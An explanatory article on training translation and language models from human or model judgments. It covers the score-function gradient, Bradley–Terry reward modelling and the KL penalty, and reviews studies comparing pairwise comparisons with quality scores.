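# Training Neural Sequence Models from Pairwise Preferences Instead of Quality Scores

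## How a sequence model can learn from judgments of its outputs

A neural sequence model is a network that turns an input into an output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Machine translation systems and large language models both work this way. Developers usually begin by training the model to imitate correct outputs. Preference training uses a weaker signal, a person's judgment of which of two outputs for the same input is better. The training procedure then changes the network to make outputs like the preferred one more probable. Machine translation researchers developed such methods from 2016 onwards, and related methods are now a standard stage in training chat models.

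### The probability of a whole output

At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input $x$ and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a complete output $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of these token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 make an output with probability 0.18. Long outputs have tiny probabilities, so software works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over outputs, is called the policy.

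Supervised training raises the log-probability of the reference output for each input, which works well where references exist. Kreutzer (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation*, notes that producing them takes professional translators or skilled bilinguals, whereas users of a translated product page can often tell only whether the text makes sense or served their purpose. In some settings, nobody could supply a reference. A listener following a live speech translation has time for a quick verdict at most, and many requests to a chat model have no single correct answer.

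Imitation also has a technical weakness, known as exposure bias. During training the model continues a reference text, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. Feedback on the model's own outputs trains it under the conditions it meets in use.

### Three kinds of feedback on one translation

Suppose the model translates the German sentence "Der Vertrag läuft Ende März aus" as "The contract runs at the end of March."

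A translator can correct a model's translation to "The contract expires at the end of March." The correction is a new reference, and it shows which word was wrong. A rater can instead give the translation a score, such as 2 on a 5-point scale. This is cardinal feedback, which rates the output as poor but doesn't show what is wrong with it. Or the rater can read a second translation, "The contract ends in late March," and judge it better than the first. This is a pairwise preference, with the second translation as the chosen output and the first as the rejected one. It includes no score or correction, so both translations could be good or both could be bad.

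Comparing two outputs takes less expertise than correcting one. In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) measured the burden of feedback by the number of outputs judged, so feedback on two outputs counted as twice the burden of feedback on one. They also doubted that users would always give feedback on two outputs. Their measure does not account for how long a person takes to make each kind of judgment or how reliable the judgment is.

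### Bandit feedback and the pretrained start

Scores and comparisons are both bandit feedback, which means they evaluate only the output or pair that the model produced, without giving the correct answer. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler who pulls one arm finds out what that arm paid, but not what the others would have paid. Similarly, a score of 2 for "runs at the end of March" doesn't show what score "expires" would have received.

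*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the training of chat models in the same terms. The whole completion counts as one action, receives one reward, and does not affect which prompt comes next.

If each possible output is an arm of a bandit, there are far too many arms to try. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, used a vocabulary of 30,000 words and sentences of up to 50 words, which allows about $10^{224}$ different outputs of the full length. A network with random weights would almost never produce a sentence that earns a reward, and it can't learn if every output scores zero. Training therefore starts from a pretrained model, which already puts most of its probability on fluent outputs related to the input. Sampling from this model still gives some variety, which is necessary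 because a policy that always produces the same output collects no new information. Too much variety is also a problem, since a policy that is close to uniform collects feedback on gibberish.

Kreutzer and colleagues trained a French-to-English model on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, then adapted it to news commentary using only scores of its outputs. Their best subword model rose from 27.2 to 31.3 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. Continued training on the 40,000 reference translations for the new domain reached 33.3, so training on scores achieved about two thirds of the gain from training on references. However, the scores were computed from reference translations hidden from the model, and human ratings are noisier.

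### The score-function gradient

To improve the policy, the training procedure needs a direction in which to move the weights. A rater's 2 out of 5 does not supply one, because nobody can differentiate a rater. What one can differentiate is the probability of the output. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of output $y$ and $J$ for the expected reward on input $x$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
J(\theta) &= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \\
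\nabla J(\theta) &= \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \\
&= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The third line uses the identity $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$. Statisticians call $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ the score function, which is unrelated to a rater's score. The last line is an average over outputs sampled from the policy, so a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of it. REINFORCE, the algorithm Ronald Williams published in 1992, samples an output, obtains its reward, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the output's log-probability, and takes a small step in the resulting direction.

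An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. The log-probability is a sum over tokens, so every token in the output gets the same multiplier, and the good words "the end of March" are rewarded or penalized along with "runs". Random sampling adds more noise.

The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward, using $r(x,y) - b$ in its place. As long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled output, the average gradient stays the same, because the subtracted term averages to zero:

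$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, b\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

A small example shows how a baseline helps. A policy has two possible outputs, A with reward 0.8 and B with reward 0.6. Each has probability 0.5, and a single weight (the log-odds of A) controls the balance between them. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to that weight is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, sampling A gives an update of +0.40 and sampling B gives −0.30. The average is +0.05, which is the right direction, but half of all steps make the worse output more probable. Subtracting a baseline of 0.7 from each reward changes the updates to 0.1 × 0.5 and −0.1 × −0.5. Both equal +0.05, so the choice of sample no longer adds noise.

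The effect also appears in real problems, though less cleanly. Kreutzer and colleagues used the running average of past rewards as their baseline and gained around 1 further BLEU point. The way the reward is written can also imply a baseline. Using BLEU on a 0-to-1 scale as the reward pushes up the probability of every sampled output, some more than others. Minimizing the loss 1 − BLEU amounts to using a baseline of 1, which pushes down the probability of every sampled output except a perfect one. The two have the same expected gradient, but Kreutzer and colleagues found the first more effective for neural models and the second more effective for older log-linear models.

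For large language models, a second network can learn to predict the expected reward of each prompt and serve as the baseline. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) notes that many recent systems avoid this network by sampling several outputs for the same prompt and comparing their rewards, as the algorithms RLOO and GRPO do.

### The Bradley–Terry model

A baseline already makes a score relative: what counts is whether an output did better or worse than usual. A pairwise preference is relative from the start, but it arrives without any number, and the same pair may get different verdicts from different people. Relating such verdicts to quality takes an assumption about how they come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. It gives each output a hidden quality $q$ and sets the probability of preferring A to B at

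$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(q_A - q_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B)}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal qualities give 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

If translation A has quality 1.2 and translation B has quality 0.2, the difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, so judges should prefer A about 73 times in 100. Adding 5 to both qualities leaves the difference unchanged, so the probability is also unchanged.

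The formula can also be used to calculate the difference in quality from how often judges choose each output. If judges choose A 90% of the time, the implied difference is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. However many comparisons are collected, they determine only differences in quality and not the common level, because qualities of 1.2 and 0.2 predict the same verdicts as 6.2 and 5.2. The size of the differences is not arbitrary, since doubling both qualities in the example, to 2.4 and 0.4, raises the probability that judges choose A to 0.881.

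Pairwise preferences don't show the absolute level of quality, but this does little harm when training a policy. As in the baseline argument, adding a constant to the rewards of all outputs for one input doesn't change the expected gradient. The level does matter to someone deciding whether a translation is fit to publish, and a score provides that information directly.

One can also use the Bradley–Terry formula to train a reward model, a network that gives any output a number, by choosing weights that make the observed judgments probable. Real judgments do not always fit the formula (a group of judges may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A), so the numbers are reliable only to the extent that the judgments do fit.

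### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy that optimizes it without restraint can end up with outputs that earn high rewards and read badly. Unrestrained optimization can also wear away what pretraining put into the model. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training:

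$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ r(x,y) \big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

averaged over the inputs in the training set. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it equals the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over outputs sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model finds improbable. As Lambert explains, a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point and a smaller one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

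Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. One output has a reward of 2.0 and a log-probability of −20 under the policy and −35 under the reference model. Its penalty is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, which leaves 0.5. Another output has a reward of 1.5 and log-probabilities of −22 and −24, so its penalty is 0.2, which leaves 1.3. The second output therefore scores higher under the objective, despite its lower reward.

Adding a constant to every reward for an input again does not change the best policy, but multiplying the rewards does. Doubling them all has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards.

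### Measuring the result

Three measures recur in this literature.

- BLEU is the geometric mean of the shares of an output's one- to four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, reduced when the output is shorter than the reference.
- gGLEU is the smaller of precision and recall for matching word sequences up to a set length, and it suits single sentences.
- Win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's output to a baseline system's, with each tie counting as half a win.

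BLEU and gGLEU need a reference translation, so researchers mostly evaluate chat models by win rate. Counting each tie as half a win, a model with 210 wins, 40 ties and 150 losses has a win rate of (210 + 20)/400, or 57.5%. The judge is often another language model, and such judges tend to favour longer answers. To correct for this, a length-controlled win rate uses a logistic regression fitted to the verdicts, with length difference as one predictor, to estimate what the win rate would have been if the answers were equally long.

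*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) found that correcting win rates for length raised the benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built from users' votes, to 0.98. The models that fell most places on the benchmark were open models trained on human feedback. The correction made little difference in *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), where raw and length-controlled win rates were within one or two points of each other.

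## Deciding whether to ask for comparisons or scores

Designers of feedback tasks often assume that people compare more reliably than they score, an idea that goes back at least to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 work on comparative judgment. To give a translation 3 out of 5, a rater has to decide what a 3 means and apply that standard consistently to hundreds of translations, whereas picking the better of two translations requires no such standard. Two raters may settle on different standards, and one rater's standard may drift during an afternoon.

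Scores of 4 and 2 show which of two translations is better and also by how much. Anyone who has the scores can work out the comparison, but not the reverse. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can't add information to it. This guarantees that scores never do worse than comparisons only if people compare two things by scoring each one and picking the higher score, and experiments suggest that they don't.

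### Seven tasks in two formats

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, recruited 100 people for each of seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. They randomly gave each person either a scoring or a comparing version of the task. In the circle task, for example, scorers estimated what fraction of a box a circle filled, and comparers picked which of two circles filled more of its box. To make the two formats comparable, they turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, and counted a tie as half an error.

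| Task | Error, comparisons | Error, scores | Time, comparisons | Time, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Estimating circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Guessing ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Estimating distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
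| Identifying the pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Rating the relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so the error in those two rows is the rate at which people's answers disagreed. The times are medians for the whole task. Comparing may have taken less time partly because people had fewer answers to give.

Comparisons had the lower error and took less time in all seven tasks, but the advantage varied widely. For distances between cities, converted scores were barely better than chance. For taglines, the task most like judging a translation or a chat response, the gap was only 2 points, which is weak evidence of any difference with about 50 people per version.

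Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare items by first scoring each one, because converted scores would then have done about as well as direct comparisons. Someone can be sure that New York is farther from Los Angeles than from Chicago without knowing either distance in miles. If they had to estimate both distances, each estimate would contain an error, and the difference between the estimates would contain both errors. Suppose two outputs differ in quality by 1 point and each score has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of about 1.41 points, and the scores put the two outputs in the wrong order about 24% of the time. A direct comparison can avoid the part of the noise that comes from using the scale.

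### Why the noise decides

A lower error per judgment does not settle the matter, since each comparison also provides less information. To weigh the two effects, Shah and colleagues calculated how accurately each format can recover the hidden qualities of $d$ items from $n$ judgments spread evenly over the items or pairs. They assumed that a score is the item's quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. For comparisons they used the Thurstone model, which resembles the Bradley–Terry model but has a normal curve in place of the logistic one, with noise $\sigma_o$. When $n$ is large enough, the best achievable squared error per item, in the worst case, is

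$$\text{scores: } \frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between } 0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \text{ and } \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where $\kappa = \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\,\big(1 - \Phi(2B/\sigma_o)\big)$, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $B$ is the largest absolute quality an item can have. The formula for scores is simple averaging. With 10 items, 100 scores and noise of 1 point, each item gets 10 scores, and its average has an expected squared error of 0.1.

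In both formats the error is proportional to $d/n$. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) proves the same scaling for a broad class of comparison models that includes Bradley–Terry. Collecting more judgments therefore helps both formats equally, so the better format depends on the noise in each, not on the size of the project. This makes a pilot worthwhile, because a noise level measured on a few items also applies to thousands.

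However, the theorem alone isn't enough to choose between comparisons and scores, because its two bounds for comparisons are very far apart. Since $\kappa$ is never above 0.25, the factor $5/\kappa^2$ is at least 80. The theorem therefore guarantees an advantage for comparisons only if a score is at least nine times as noisy as a comparison, and few real tasks will have such a large difference in noise.

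Shah and colleagues also tested pooled judgments on three tasks with known answers. They repeatedly drew five workers from each format, estimated the items' values from their answers, and rescaled the estimates to run from −1 to 1. For city distances, the squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, it was 0.358 and 0.350, which is no real difference given how much the results varied between draws, even though individual scores had put more pairs in the wrong order than individual comparisons. Comparisons still ranked the items more accurately in all three tasks.

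### Star ratings that taught nothing

None of these tasks involved training a model. The first large attempt to train a translation model on real users' judgments used scores, and it failed. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) had 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers gave to Spanish translations of about 69,000 English product titles. Half of the titles had five stars.

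Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the titles. Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05), and the experts hardly agreed with one another (0.12 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). One title listing varieties of bean seeds averaged 1.0 from shoppers and 4.66 from experts. Shoppers had no instructions on what the stars meant, and some may have been rating the photograph, the product or their purchase.

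Training on the ratings did not improve the model, which scored 28.38 BLEU before training and 28.19 afterwards. It also scored 28.19 when the researchers randomly shuffled the ratings among the translations. Treating the five-star translations as references raised BLEU to 34.35, but a random selection of the same size raised it almost as much, to 34.16, so the model was learning from the product titles rather than the ratings.

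Shoppers' behaviour was a better signal than their opinions. When a shopper searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the title words that matched the search. The match with shoppers' searches was 63.2% after training on the clicked titles without this reward, and 68.1% with it.

The eBay study did not include comparisons, so it can't show whether they would have worked. Shoppers who rated the photograph might also have based their comparisons on photographs. But the study suggested that the reliability of the feedback was the limiting factor, and the next study measured reliability for both scores and comparisons.

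### Eight hundred translations, scored and compared

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, compared scores with pairwise comparisons, from rating through to training a translation model. They translated German sentences from TED talks with two systems and chose 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but differed as much as possible in their overlap with a reference. Sixteen university students scored the 800 translations one at a time on a 5-point scale. Fourteen compared them in pairs and could answer "no preference". All were fluent in German and English. Raters saw a quarter of the material twice, which showed how consistent each of them was.

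Agreement between raters was almost the same in both formats. Krippendorff's alpha, which runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.2308 for scores and 0.2385 for comparisons. Standardizing each rater's scores raised alpha for scores to 0.2820. Only the difference between standardized and unstandardized scores was statistically significant.

Comparers were more consistent with themselves than scorers, with an average alpha of 0.5085 against 0.4014. That fits the common claim, and the authors suggest that a second translation gives raters more cues. But the difference was not significant ($p = 0.16$), and with 30 raters in total, only a large difference would have been significant. The students also found comparing slightly easier, rating it 5.7 on average against 4.8 for scoring, on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy).

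Standardizing a rater's scores means subtracting their average from each one and dividing the result by their spread. If one rater gives three translations 5, 4 and 3, and a harsher rater gives the same translations 3, 2 and 1, both sets become +1, 0 and −1, which removes the disagreement. Comparisons have no average or spread to correct, and they don't need correcting for harshness because a harsh rater is equally harsh on both members of a pair. But raters also differ in which errors they mind most and how readily they answer "no preference", and Kreutzer and colleagues had no way to adjust the comparisons for these differences.

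Scores and comparisons were also noisy for different reasons. Much of the noise in scores came from unreliable raters. Keeping only the eight most self-consistent scorers raised agreement on standardized scores to 0.5059, while keeping the five most consistent comparers raised agreement on comparisons to 0.3912. The noise in comparisons came more from the items, especially pairs of similar translations that both had errors. Dropping up to 30% of the items, those with the most disagreement, raised agreement to 0.3519 for comparisons and 0.3236 for scores. Removing disputed items automatically raises agreement somewhat, but the pattern suggests that a project collecting scores gains most from screening its raters and standardizing their scores, while one collecting comparisons gains from choosing its pairs well.

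### From the ratings to a better translation model

A few hundred judgments are too few to train a translation model on directly, so Kreutzer and colleagues used them to train reward models, one by predicting the standardized scores and one by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the comparisons. They supplemented the judgments with 90,000 automatically scored translations from another domain.

The researchers tested the reward models on 1,314 new translations by correlating the predicted rewards with translation edit rate, the amount of editing needed to turn a translation into the reference. Less editing is better, so a good reward model has a strongly negative correlation. The model trained on scores reached −0.2193 and the model trained on comparisons −0.1310. Both correlations are weak, and the researchers suspect that the models, especially the one trained on comparisons, overfitted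 the small training set. Unreliable raters can't fully explain the gap between the models, because it was about the same when the labels were computed from reference translations.

Two features of the test also favoured scores. First, the scoring group labelled 800 translations, while the comparing group labelled only 400 pairs. Second, the correlation depends on how translations of different sentences rank against each other, and only the scores provide information about that, because each comparison was between two translations of the same sentence.

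Comparing the final translation models is a fairer test of the two kinds of feedback. Before training on feedback, the model scored 27.0 BLEU on TED talks. Training it with a reward model built from quality scores raised this to 28.1, and training it with a reward model built from comparisons raised it to 27.8. Both improvements were significant. With reference translations for the new domain, the model could have gained up to 7 points.

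Scores therefore beat comparisons by 0.3 BLEU in one study with one language pair, small reward models and 30 students. The pairs also had unusually large differences in quality, which should have made them easy to compare. The result is good evidence that comparisons are not automatically more reliable or easier to learn from, but much weaker evidence that scores are better in general.

### Matched data for a large language model

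The two formats are hard to compare fairly on chat models because most public data sets contain only one of them. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both for the same prompts and responses. Annotators first scored two responses on several 5-point scales, including helpfulness. They then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

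Agreement on these graded preferences was moderate at first, with a weighted kappa of 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and dropped pairs where even these diverged or averaged to no preference. Discarding this disagreement raised the kappa to 0.878, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness scores, and left 6,766 pairs for training.

The reward models were trained from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a known better response.

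| Training data for the reward model | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Scores, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 |

Scores and comparisons came out nearly even, but only when the comparisons included a strength. Without it they trailed by 1.5 points. To use the strength $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the researchers multiplied the Bradley–Terry loss by it:

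$$L = -m \,\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $r$ is the reward model's output. When both responses get the same reward, the loss is 0.69 for a slight preference and 2.08 for a strong one, so pairs with a strong preference change the model more.

The best result came from using both formats in turn. The researchers first trained the model to predict helpfulness scores, then continued training it on the weighted comparisons. The extrapolation step extends the change in the model's weights between those two stages by a factor of 1.52, which the researchers found by search.

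Scores and comparisons complement each other because a 5-point scale is coarse. Annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Converting existing scores into comparisons worked poorly in Wang and colleagues' early experiments, as it had in the crowdsourced tasks. They attribute this to annotators scoring responses one by one without thinking about how they would rank them.

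One weakness of the design is that the same people scored the responses just before comparing them, so their preferences may partly reflect their scores. Across all pairs, the preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. The scores and preferences might have differed more if separate groups of annotators had provided them.

### Ratings and comparisons that contradict each other

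In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had thirteen crowdworkers rate responses from the chat model Alpaca-7B on a 7-point scale. A separate group of thirteen compared the same responses in pairs, with ties allowed. The result implied by the ratings matched the direct comparison for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

Most of the mismatches between comparisons and scores involved ties. In 45% of the pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. In 14.2%, the two formats gave opposite winners. Among pairs where both formats gave a winner, they disagreed on about a third.

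Ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of this. When Bansal and colleagues measured agreement among the comparers, they gave half credit whenever only one of two answers was a tie, and agreement came to 62.7%. Under the same rule, ratings and comparisons agree about 63% of the time. But the second figure uses answers pooled from three people on each side, which should agree more often than single answers do. So the format probably contributes something, though far less than the headline figure suggests. In one example, comparers chose a response because it was dense with information, while raters marked it down for the same reason.

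A more troubling result is that the favored type of training feedback depended on how people evaluated the responses. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses to a prompt, and measured win rates against an older OpenAI model. When people judged by comparing, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people judged by rating, the model trained on comparisons raised it by 4.3 points and the one trained on ratings by 5.

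The comparison model's large lead disappeared when the evaluators gave ratings. The test may not have been fair, since one model was trained on 46,500 comparisons and the other on 24,600 ratings. But win rates are based on comparisons, so published win rates may favor models trained on comparisons. Evaluating with both comparisons and ratings would help a team find out which format trains the better model.

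### When the judge is a language model

The same choice arises when language models supply the judgments. A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, and a pairwise judge compares two. For example, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) prompts its pointwise judge for a whole number from 0 to 100, while its pairwise judge answers A, B or tie and adds a confidence rating.

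*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest advantage for seeing both responses. The study tested eight models as judges of how native-like responses were in 47 language varieties. The pairwise judge sees both responses and scores each from 1 to 5 instead of picking a winner, and the researchers work out the preference from the scores. For GPT-4.1, this preference matched the human one on 59.2% of pairs, up from 41.7% with pointwise scoring. The smallest gain, for Llama-3.1-8B, was more than 10 percentage points. The scores also became more accurate. Showing a pointwise judge three graded examples helped much less than showing it a second response.

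The human annotators in *MENLO* also saw both responses side by side, so the pairwise judges were working under the same conditions as the people they had to match. That may account for some of the gain. The annotators gave scores, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.84, far above the 0.23 to 0.28 of the students who scored TED translations. They had detailed rubrics, a screening test and feedback from experts, as well as a second response to look at. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these mattered most, but the agreement in *MENLO* shows that scores can be reliable.

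Tests from 2026 do not show that either method is better in general. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference between pointwise and pairwise judging, although many of the models gave every reply the same score, so all their pairs were ties. When a model did vary its scores, pointwise judging could be clearly better. For example, when Qwen 2.5 72B judged whether replies were coherent, its agreement with human labels was 0.353 using scores and 0.245 using comparisons.

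*Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap in favour of comparisons, with agreement between people and models of 0.578 for pointwise judgments and 0.86 for pairwise ones. But the gap may come from the questions as much as from the format, because the pointwise task was to decide whether an argument was political at all, while the pairwise task was to decide which of two political arguments was further to the right.

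Sometimes scores can be compared within each pair but not across a whole data set. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges' scores shifted considerably with the language of the response, while their accuracy, meaning how often they scored the better response at least as high as the worse one, stayed fairly stable. One judge's accuracy on chat responses was 81.4% in English, 79.4% in Italian and 76.1% in Russian. If a judge's scores shift in this way, a fixed cut-off, such as keeping only responses that score above 7, would treat languages unequally. Comparing two responses in the same language would be safer.

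Combining the formats helps model judges too. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) made comparisons from a judge's existing pointwise training items and trained the judge on both. Its macro-F1 rose by 2.5 points to 90.4, and it still scored one item at a time in use.

### Running a pilot

Because results vary so much by task, Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few judgments in both formats, estimating the noise in each, and then choosing between them. A team training a model that writes text could run this kind of pilot.

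1. Sample two outputs for each of about 60 inputs from the model in training. Don't select pairs with an obvious winner, unless the real project will do the same.
2. Ask two or three experts to discuss each pair and agree on a verdict. If nobody can supply a trustworthy verdict, use the rate of disagreement among the raters instead.
3. Split the raters into two groups at random. One group scores the outputs and the other compares them, with equally careful instructions. Repeat some items later to check consistency, and record the time per judgment.
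4. Standardize each rater's scores and work out which output they favour in each pair, counting ties as half an error. Calculate the error rate of both formats against the experts' verdicts.
5. Draw small panels of raters from each group at random, with the same total cost in both formats. Average the scores or take the majority vote, and count how often each panel is wrong.

The last step matters because the format with the lower individual error can have the higher error once answers are pooled. Suppose a single comparison is wrong 28% of the time and a single pair of scores 30% of the time, at the same cost. If errors are independent, the majority of five comparisons is wrong about 14% of the time. Averaging five scores for each output also uses the size of the differences. With normally distributed noise and the same quality gap in every pair, the averages rank the two outputs wrongly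 only about 12% of the time. If single comparisons were wrong 24% of the time, however, a majority of five would be wrong about 9% of the time, and comparisons would be more accurate than scores.

The number of judgments the pilot needs depends on the gap between the two formats' error rates. If the rates are 6% and 18%, as in the circle task, about 60 independent judgments per format are enough for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Telling 24% from 30% takes about 440 per format, or about five hours of comparisons at 40 seconds each. Telling 28% from 30% would take more than 4,000 per format, which is too many for a pilot.

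When the formats are that close, the choice can depend on how the feedback will be used. A team that also wants to filter out bad responses needs scores. The reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on scores gives values that typically stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the original scale. Their best model, which finished its training on comparisons, gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7, with no such fixed meaning. If the feedback will only be used to train the policy, comparisons that record the strength of each preference are a reasonable default. If raters have already read both responses, asking them to score each one and then choose between them adds little work and provides both kinds of feedback.

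## Choosing which outputs to pair and how to record the answer

A pairwise comparison can only give evidence for a wording that appears in at least one of the two outputs. If both translations of "Der Vertrag läuft Ende März aus" say that the contract "runs", the rater's preference gives the model no evidence for "expires". A project using pairwise comparisons therefore has to decide which outputs to pair, and which answers raters can give, before it collects any labels.

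### Where the two outputs come from

The simplest way to get a pair is to sample the policy twice on the same input. The policy is likely to produce both outputs of such an on-policy pair, so the preference judgment applies to its current behavior. However, the two samples often share the same faults. Taking one output from another model or a human writer adds wordings that the policy rarely produces. Developers can also deliberately damage a good output, for example by changing one token, so they know which of the two versions is worse.

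A pair stays on-policy only briefly, because training makes some of the policy's earlier outputs improbable. Keeping pairs on-policy therefore requires new judgments throughout training, whereas one stored set can train many models. Most recent studies of pair selection use stored pairs and direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the policy's probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

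Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on each of three stored sets of pairs. One set was close to on-policy because it paired two outputs from a Qwen model of that size. The other two paired such an output with one from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model or a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. When only reliable simulated users supplied the labels, the trained model beat its starting version 67% of the time with each set, so the source of the outputs made no difference there. The experiment can't show what fresh pairs generated during training would have added.

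A policy can improve slightly by learning from pairs in which its own output is always the better one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own responses instead lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's responses lowered it to 63.2.

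### Learning from two weak outputs

Geng and colleagues call this delta learning. They hypothesize that the gap between the two outputs can improve a policy even when both are too weak to imitate. They demonstrated it with an easily counted feature, the number of sections with bold headings in a response.

| Training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model | Sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
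| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer one response with 3 sections to another with 3 | 6.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |

Imitation steered the model towards three sections, but the comparisons always favoured more, so it ended up turning almost every word into a heading.

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. There a model is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the correct one. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of this angle for the student, and $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ the cosines for the two teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels. Training can improve the student if

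$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 s > 0$$

where $s$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. With a student at 0.8 and teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, the first term is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student can improve as long as $s$ is below 0.09. In high dimensions $s$ is usually close to zero, so most pairs of teachers with a gap between them will do, even if both are worse than the student.

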